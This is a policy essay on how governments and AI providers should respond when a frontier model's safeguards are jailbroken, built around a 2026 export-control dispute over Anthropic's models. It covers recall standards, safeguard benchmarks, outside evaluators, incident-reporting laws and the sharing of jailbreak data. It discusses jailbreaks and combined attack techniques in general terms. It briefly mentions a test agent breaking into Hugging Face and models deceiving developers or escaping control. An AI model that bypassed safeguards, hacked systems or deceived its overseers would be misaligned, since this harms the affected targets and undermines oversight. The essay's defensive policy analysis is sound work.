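### Whether the bypass justified a ban

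The administration gave several reasons for imposing export controls on Anthropic. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof". On a call that day, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". An official later told Politico that the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to the privacy association IAPP.

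The letter instead warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a fear that someone in China had already gained access to Mythos. That would fit the letter better than a jailbreak would, but a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have solved that problem. The jailbreak was still probably the main concern, because a US official told the Financial Times that patching it could end the dispute.

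Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws the model had identified were minor and already known. It warned that recalling models over findings like these would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Sacks's account and Anthropic's are compatible on one point, since Amodei could have been asking for better evidence while officials heard a refusal.

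The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had got the kind of help any defender would want, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she predicted that any attempt at a fix would only weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right, since the fix interrupted harmless coding work more often.

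The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, reportedly praised the original safeguards. This also appears to support Anthropic, since the praise is hard to reconcile with a recall. However, the praise comes from Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Krikorian also writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration told the center to stop publishing while it carried out the order.

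The strongest argument for the government is the harm the bypass might have made possible. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos. Anthropic's own results lend this some support, because Mythos 5 had built working Firefox exploits about ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The Hacker News quotes Anthropic's security team warning that a lone operator could now turn a month of software patches into working exploits in an afternoon. If a simple bypass could open up those abilities, officials had good reason to act before anyone proved that it did.

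Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, doubts that Anthropic was so far ahead. He cites a UK AI Security Institute attack simulation that the earlier Mythos Preview completed in three of ten tries and GPT-5.5 in two. One extra success in ten could easily be luck. But the simulation didn't include Mythos 5, so it doesn't show how far ahead that model was.

Nobody has published an example of the Amazon technique eliciting anything that weaker models couldn't produce. On the public evidence, the ban was out of proportion to the bypass, although the NSA may have seen evidence that isn't public.

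Anthropic could also have handled the day better by voluntarily pausing Fable over the weekend. A pause would have given both sides time to test the technique, and would have disrupted customers far less than 18 days of controls. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic should have taken Fable down even though the government lacked good grounds in this case. It also argues that the government needs the power to take such a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency.

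Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over it. The administration called the ban unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked it to his own quarrel with the company. OpenAI's models faced no similar ban, although Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

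### The legal basis

The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the government no power to stop a release. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework by August 1. Under the framework, developers could show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified.

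The order states that its section on releases does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also contains no procedure for withdrawing a model already on sale. But it does not cancel the government's existing powers under other laws, so officials could look to those laws for authority.

U.S. officials chose export control. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

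The legal difficulty is whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. When a customer in Paris uses Fable 5, the model's files stay on the provider's servers and the customer receives only the answer. Within the United States, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use is not a release, because users never see the model's files or source code and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backward from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the rule on releases inside the United States still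 excludes finished programs.

Rozenshtein considers whether the models' answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build attack software. That reading might cover some dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

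Another weakness is the rule the letter cited. The regulation concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter barred foreign nationals from every country. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, called the authority plausible. The Harvard essay, written when the letter's text was available, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before the department lifted the controls.

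Even a clearly lawful export ban would have been a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, but the order barred only foreigners. American attackers lost access only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research center at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that the tool was "very poorly suited" to its purpose because it kept allied governments from using the models for cyber defense just when they needed to. The European Commission had only recently gained access.

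The ban on foreign employees could also have slowed work on the safeguards, since some of the researchers best able to fix them were not American. Rozenshtein warned of this at the time, and two weeks later the department exempted foreign employees from the ban for Mythos 5.

### Holding a model back before release

OpenAI delayed Astra before any customer depended on it. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was Critical, its highest danger level. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached that conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and expanded its testing of the safeguards.

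By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and cleared Astra for release. It gave the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and expected the safeguards to block more legitimate work than it wanted in the long run. The announcements came 25 days apart, a week longer than the controls on Fable 5 lasted, but no customer lost a tool they were already using.

OpenAI delayed Astra not only because of hostile users but also to stop it from attacking systems on its own, after an earlier test agent had broken into Hugging Face. The company had a financial reason to release the model quickly, though. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defense as a critical source of revenue.

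In an essay published on November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, because its misuse classifiers fell short of what it thought stronger models needed. He added that the pause had delayed some launches. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

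The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and some news coverage confused the two. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) distinguishes them and notes that Anthropic withdrew no existing model. Customers could still use Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on November 9.

Companies don't always hold back a model because they are worried about it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic described an internal system it called "Model 2" as one of many experimental versions that it never intends to release. Anthropic's staff used it heavily. Keeping a model internal protects it from hostile customers, but not from a hostile employee or a thief with an employee's login.

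Holding back a model has clear advantages over recalling it, because the provider can test without a 90-minute deadline and attackers have had no chance to collect working jailbreaks. It may also cost less than companies fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the November announcement, although one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

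The main problem is that outsiders can't check the decision. Amodei's statement gave no error rate for the classifiers and no score the classifiers would have to reach, so Anthropic could resume releases after even a trivial improvement. A provider would make its pause more credible by stating in advance what test the new safeguards must pass and having someone outside the company run it.

A pause by one company also does little if attackers can use a competitor's equally capable model. An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposes that a developer pause when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities and notify other developers so they can pause related work. The developers would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. This would remove attackers' easiest alternative if the companies took part and agreed on the test.

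### Choices short of withdrawal

A provider that discovers a serious jailbreak can usually do something less drastic than switching the model off.

| Measure | Cost to honest users | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Block a topic | Defenders and researchers lose help with that topic | The jailbreak hides the topic from the classifier |
| Restrict access to vetted users | Everyone without approval loses the feature or the model | A criminal steals or abuses an approved account |
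| Reroute requests to a weaker model | Some answers get worse | The weaker model can do the same harm |
| Add monitoring | Less privacy | The harm happens before anyone reacts |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone loses it | Attackers can use an equally capable model elsewhere |

A provider's first step might be to block the topic, but a jailbreak has often already gotten past the classifier that would do the blocking. Until the provider can retrain that classifier, it may have to block much more than the dangerous requests. In June, for example, Anthropic could have stopped Fable 5 from reviewing any code for flaws. That would have annoyed many programmers for a few days, but writers, students and most businesses would have kept access to the model.

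Anthropic could have taken the gentler step of sending all code reviews to Opus 4.8 during the investigation, since Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to that model. The behavior that alarmed officials would still have been possible, because Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. But Opus 4.8 is much worse at building exploits, so rerouting would have prevented what officials feared might come next.

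Restricting access to vetted users is best when the dangerous ability is also valuable to defenders. The department accepted this approach for Mythos 5, and OpenAI took it with Astra's advanced abilities. A provider can restrict access quickly only if it has already vetted people. In June, Anthropic had a list of Glasswing partners but no similar list of trusted Fable 5 users.

Monitoring is the least disruptive measure and works best alongside the others. If the provider finds no earlier use of a newly reported jailbreak in its logs, it has more time for a careful repair. If it finds 50 accounts using the technique against hospitals, it should restrict the model at once and warn the victims.

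CNAS ranks the possible responses roughly by severity. The government would first have the provider patch the jailbreak, then correct wider faults in the safeguards, limit access to people with verified identities and, for the highest risks, cut off public access. It could also help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target, which is the only step that still helps if the attackers switch to another model.

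### What a recall standard would have to specify

The standard should first set the level of danger that justifies a recall. Suppose 100 attackers are using a jailbreak, and 90 could get equally good help from other models. Withdrawing the model would hinder only the other ten, while every honest customer would lose access to it. If no other model could help any of the attackers, withdrawal would hinder all 100. A recall therefore makes sense when a jailbreak provides a seriously harmful ability that attackers can't get elsewhere, and the provider can't quickly contain the jailbreak by milder means.

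A shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, like the one Anthropic has drafted, could form part of the test for withdrawing or holding back a model. The test should also include whether attackers are already using the jailbreak and how fast it is spreading. It should apply equally to every company with a comparably dangerous model, or a recall will mostly move attackers and customers to a competitor.

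Before ordering a provider to withdraw a model, the government should give it a written finding detailed enough to reproduce the problem, even if some of the intelligence stays secret. An independent tester should then try the jailbreak on other models. An emergency may leave no time for this, so officials could have the power to order a short suspension on preliminary evidence. The order could expire after three days unless the government produced a written finding. Officials could then act fast without keeping a model offline for weeks based only on a phone call.

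The people who assess the jailbreak should be separate from those who order the recall. The assessments that CNAS wants from CAISI and the NSA would give political leaders a technical account before they decide. Rozenshtein argues that Congress has to set the standards and procedure. He quotes an essay in which Amodei, days before the letter arrived, supported giving the government power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Those protections matter most when the government is already in court with the company, as it was in June.

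Providers need a similar arrangement internally. Each should name the people who can suspend a model at night or on a weekend, and at least one of them should have no responsibility for sales. In June, the two sides argued for hours about whether to act. With an agreed plan for limiting the affected feature, Anthropic could have offered something besides more discussion.

The provider also needs a way to appeal. Krikorian asks for a published threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision, and an independent check on it. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless, and AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* describes an open letter asking for a more transparent process. An appeal should be quick, because a company that wins after six months will already have lost customers. The order should state what the provider must do to restore access,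 such as having an outside tester confirm that a repair works. The June 30 letter lacks this clarity, since "should circumstances change" could cover almost anything.

Customers lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening, less than five hours after the letter. They could still use Anthropic's older models, but a business that had built a product around Fable 5 would have had to switch and retest it. Providers can prepare by offering an automatic fallback for the whole model, and large customers can test their products on a second model in advance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig also advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality, a burden that a recall aimed at the jailbreak itself would not create.

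A recall standard should also let vetted defenders keep their access unless they are the source of the danger. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release with help from Mythos Preview, according to Krikorian. Organizations doing similar work with Mythos 5 lost access on June 12, and the first to regain it waited two weeks.

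## Holding all providers to a common standard

Fixing or withdrawing one company's model does not change any other model. If one company refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another, as Zhipu did when Fable 5's safeguards frustrated it.

### What one well-defended model achieves

Suppose an attacker tries the same harmful request on four equally capable models. Two comply 1% of the time and the other two 30% of the time. If the results are independent, the attacker has a 52% chance of getting help from at least one. Halving the compliance rate of the two more resistant models reduces that chance only to 51.5%, while halving the rate of the other two reduces it to 29%.

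The companies with the strongest safeguards can't improve their competitors' systems, but their own refusals still have some effect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a refused attacker as being in a race to find a vulnerable model before giving up, settling for something less harmful, or attracting the attention of security staff.

Open-weight models shorten that race because no provider can watch or ban their users. An attacker who can't afford the hardware can rent it.

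A strong provider's safeguards matter most when its model can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, DeepSeek described its V4 model in April 2026 as three to six months behind the leading models. If that gap is typical, a dangerous ability that first appears in a well-defended model in January will be available without safeguards between April and July. The leading model's safeguards then give defenders three to six months, which helps only if they use the time to fix the flaws that attackers will soon be able to find.

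DeepSeek's figure is its own estimate of general performance, and the gap varies by task. Open-weight models can already write a convincing romance scam, so a leading company's filter keeps scams off its own service but protects few potential victims. But Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at building working exploits, so an attacker without access to it is at a large disadvantage.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

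Developers have usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model, which doesn't show how they compare with other developers' safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

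FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard in July 2026, is an attempt to set a common minimum. It covers help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To meet it, a model needs reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that stop a defined family of common jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help in those areas. The family includes combinations of known techniques that an attacker could easily discover.

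Developers can choose how to meet the standard. Timm and colleagues recommend independent filters on requests and answers, along with monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal signals. They also recommend testing combinations of attacks, because a model may resist two techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them. FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so a tester can draw a new sample each time, and a provider can't pass by blocking a memorized list.

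FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because failing it is much more informative than passing it. Failing shows that a model is vulnerable to mostly public methods that take few resources and that competitors already block, while passing shows only that it resisted those methods. The tests leave out adaptive attacks and long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. They also leave out fraud, propaganda and surveillance, which appear often in providers' misuse reports.

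The scoring also leaves out jailbreaks that work on most requests but fall short of FAR.AI's 75% threshold. With a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests, someone who asked 30 questions would get about 21 answers.

Governments could make the standard a condition for selling AI to public agencies, as FAR.AI suggests. They could also use the results to decide which models and subjects need the most testing, and as a starting point for international agreements.

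A purchasing rule should cover every version of the model on general sale, because civil servants are not the main threat. If it covered only the version that agencies use, a company could strengthen that version and leave its public service as weak as before. The rule should also require a new test after each major update, since Grok 4.5 was no better than Grok 4.3 in most of FAR.AI's domains. Finally, it should limit false positives, which FAR.AI's tests don't measure.

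Government purchasing rules bind only developers that sell to governments. The standard is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filters. Their developers would have to rely on safeguards inside the model, such as removing dangerous knowledge before release, which works better for biology than for hacking.

### Who checks the providers

FAR.AI tested the models with the same access as any paying customer, so other testers can easily repeat its results. But that access doesn't reveal what a provider's logs contain or what happened to a jailbreak report. Evaluators who work with the provider can learn more, but they usually have to accept limits on what they publish.

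Those limits used to be strict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI offered them payment that did not depend on their results, and gave some of them access to the models both with and without safeguards.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Main subject |
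|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Systems before release, by arrangement with companies | Government body | Publishes its findings, sometimes without naming the systems | Includes resistance to misuse |
| CAISI | Models and safeguards, mostly by voluntary arrangement | Part of the US Commerce Department | Depends on the government | Includes resistance to misuse |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Nonprofit that takes no payment for this work | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Loss of control and the pace of AI research |
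| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Limited to agreed topics | Three research groups and a company that sells AI tools | Own reports, subject to redactions | Misaligned behavior and its detection |
| FAR.AI | Ordinary API | Nonprofit | Publishes scores, and sends full jailbroken answers only to the companies | Resistance to misuse |

Governments already test safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran independent tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and safeguards were one of the four areas they covered. In 2026, the UK institute found ways past the safeguards of both GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, and CAISI, as the US institute is now called, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair.

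Both are independent of the companies but not of their governments. CAISI belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5, and the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing during that dispute.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has the deepest access of any outside group in the table. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting work with employee-like access. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though it can require redactions.

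METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain where they depended on redacted evidence.

An earlier METR review had much weaker terms but no redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block its publication. The two cases show that an evaluator with more access also sees more that the company wants to keep secret, so readers may get a better-informed conclusion but less evidence to check it against.

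In November, OpenAI announced agreements with three research groups (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying how models work inside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms:

- The pilot lasts six weeks, and Transluce takes no payment for it.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any requests for more access.
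- OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee receives the unredacted findings.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. The researchers can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. But they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse without good cause.

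OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new program falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to start the program.

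None of these embedded projects is mainly a test of whether hostile customers can get past the safeguards. OpenAI describes its first assessments as covering models "during training and internal use". METR's guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, concerns models that escape human control. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, but SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work.

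The evaluators with the deepest access are therefore mostly studying other dangers, while those who test jailbreaks often work from outside or publish only part of what they find. An evaluator with employee-like access who was assigned to study misuse could answer questions that outsiders can't, such as how many more harmless requests the June classifier blocked.

OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable if the delay has a fixed end, because otherwise a provider could keep a problem secret by not fixing it.

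Attacking the model also tests only part of a provider's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also covers third-party assessment of a company's safety and security practices. A red-teamer can show that a jailbreak works today, but it takes an auditor to find out that the provider received a report of the same jailbreak four months ago and left it unread.

### What the law requires after a jailbreak

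Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report some serious incidents. A working jailbreak usually doesn't count as a serious incident until it has led to serious harm.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
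| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The most relevant to hostile users is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Two others are injury or death after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's files, and injury or death after developers lose control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

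In California, a developer apparently wouldn't have to report a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons that circulated online for a month if nobody got hurt. If someone then used it in an attack that killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it within 15 days.

The definition also excludes most of the hacking described in providers' misuse reports, because it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight". People directed both the theft of Mexican government data and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, so neither would clearly qualify, however much damage it did.

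California requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that promised to fix serious jailbreaks within ten days but left one open for three months could have broken the law, even if no reportable incident occurred. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which is a good argument for a common standard that they don't write themselves.

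New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition that would have covered a critical failure of technical controls if it was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A serious universal jailbreak could have met that test. The final law follows California's approach more closely. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers.

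Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. How much they reveal about jailbreaks will depend on what auditors examine. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework could approve a weak system if the framework is also weak.

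The European Union deals with jailbreaks most directly. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the act. Signatories agree to build safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking, and normally to have independent outsiders evaluate their models.

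The European reporting duty still depends on harm. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A jailbreak that harmed nobody would probably not have to be reported, but if it was easy to find, it could be evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate.

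European fines are also much larger. A 3% fine on a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Regulators need evidence to impose such fines, and *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public testing system meant to supply it.

These laws can miss the weakest providers. A small company that releases a powerful open-weight model may fall below California's revenue threshold, and a foreign developer with no American office may be hard to fine. The EU does not exempt open-weight models in its highest-risk category, but a fine can't bring back copies that people have already downloaded.

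Members of Congress have proposed three broader laws, none of which has passed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, but this rule may not cover help that a criminal deliberately obtained from a model.

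### Sharing jailbreaks and threat data

When the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company stays exposed until it learns of the jailbreak. Suppose five companies would each take 20 days on average to discover it, and their discoveries are random and independent. If they don't share what they find, their combined exposure averages 100 company-days. If the first company to discover it tells the others at once, all five learn of it after four days on average, and their combined exposure falls to 20 company-days.

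Providers already share some information. OpenAI's warning led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya, and Anthropic has agreed to report significant jailbreaks to the US government. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not xAI or DeepSeek, and companies outside such a group may need its warnings most.

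Competition law makes companies cautious about sharing information, because competitors may use it to fix prices or shut out customers. The legal risk is small for purely technical warnings. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. A 2015 law protected such sharing from antitrust claims, but Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in 2025. Both the 2014 statement and the law concern cybersecurity threats, and a jailbreak that produces help with biological weapons may not count as one.

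Sharing lists of banned users is riskier than sharing techniques, because one company's mistaken ban could spread to the rest. Companies would be safer, legally and ethically, if they treated another company's ban as a reason to investigate and then made their own decisions.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Conversations may contain customers' private data, and bounty agreements can stop a researcher from warning other companies. Governments also keep evidence secret, as Anthropic complained during the June dispute.

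Finally, every recipient of a working jailbreak could leak it. If 20 companies receive it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. A recipient might also use it. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of copying Claude, so it has good reason not to send them a way past Claude's safeguards.

A neutral organization could reduce this risk by doing the testing itself. It would try the jailbreak on every company's system, give the full details only to companies whose systems failed, and tell the rest only that they had passed. If 4 of the 20 systems failed, the chance of a leak from a company would fall from 18% to about 4%, although the testing organization would become a valuable target. CNAS's proposal for testing by US government agencies would allow this, but Chinese and European companies might prefer a body independent of the US government.

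Open-weight developers are a harder case, because a warning helps them only with their next model. For models already in circulation, it may be more useful to warn attackers' likely targets, such as software maintainers and companies that sell synthetic DNA.

### Questions for an auditor

Auditors need records as well as answers. A white paper from the industry consortium MLCommons on a jailbreak benchmark includes a minimum set of documents for auditors. The auditor, not the provider, should choose which cases to examine.

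| Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Which attackers and harms must the system withstand, and what result would count as failure? | A written goal that predates the tests |
| Who has attacked the version that customers use now? | The testers' skills, hours, access and definition of success, plus a list of changes since the test |
| How many honest users do the safeguards block? | False positive rates for each sensitive subject, measured on real traffic |
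| Do the safeguards work however customers reach the model? | The same attacks run through the app, the API and each cloud partner |
| How long does misuse continue before anyone notices? | Dates of first use and detection, including for cases that outsiders found |
| Who has access with fewer safeguards? | A random sample of approvals, and proof that someone monitors those accounts |
| What happens when someone reports a jailbreak? | Twenty reports chosen at random, including some that the provider rated as minor |
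| Do repairs stop variants of the original attack? | Results from testers who hadn't seen the examples used for the repair |
| Who can restrict the model on a Saturday night? | Names, a written plan and the record of a practice run |
| What did the provider refuse to show the auditor? | A published list of refusals and redactions, with their effect on the conclusions |
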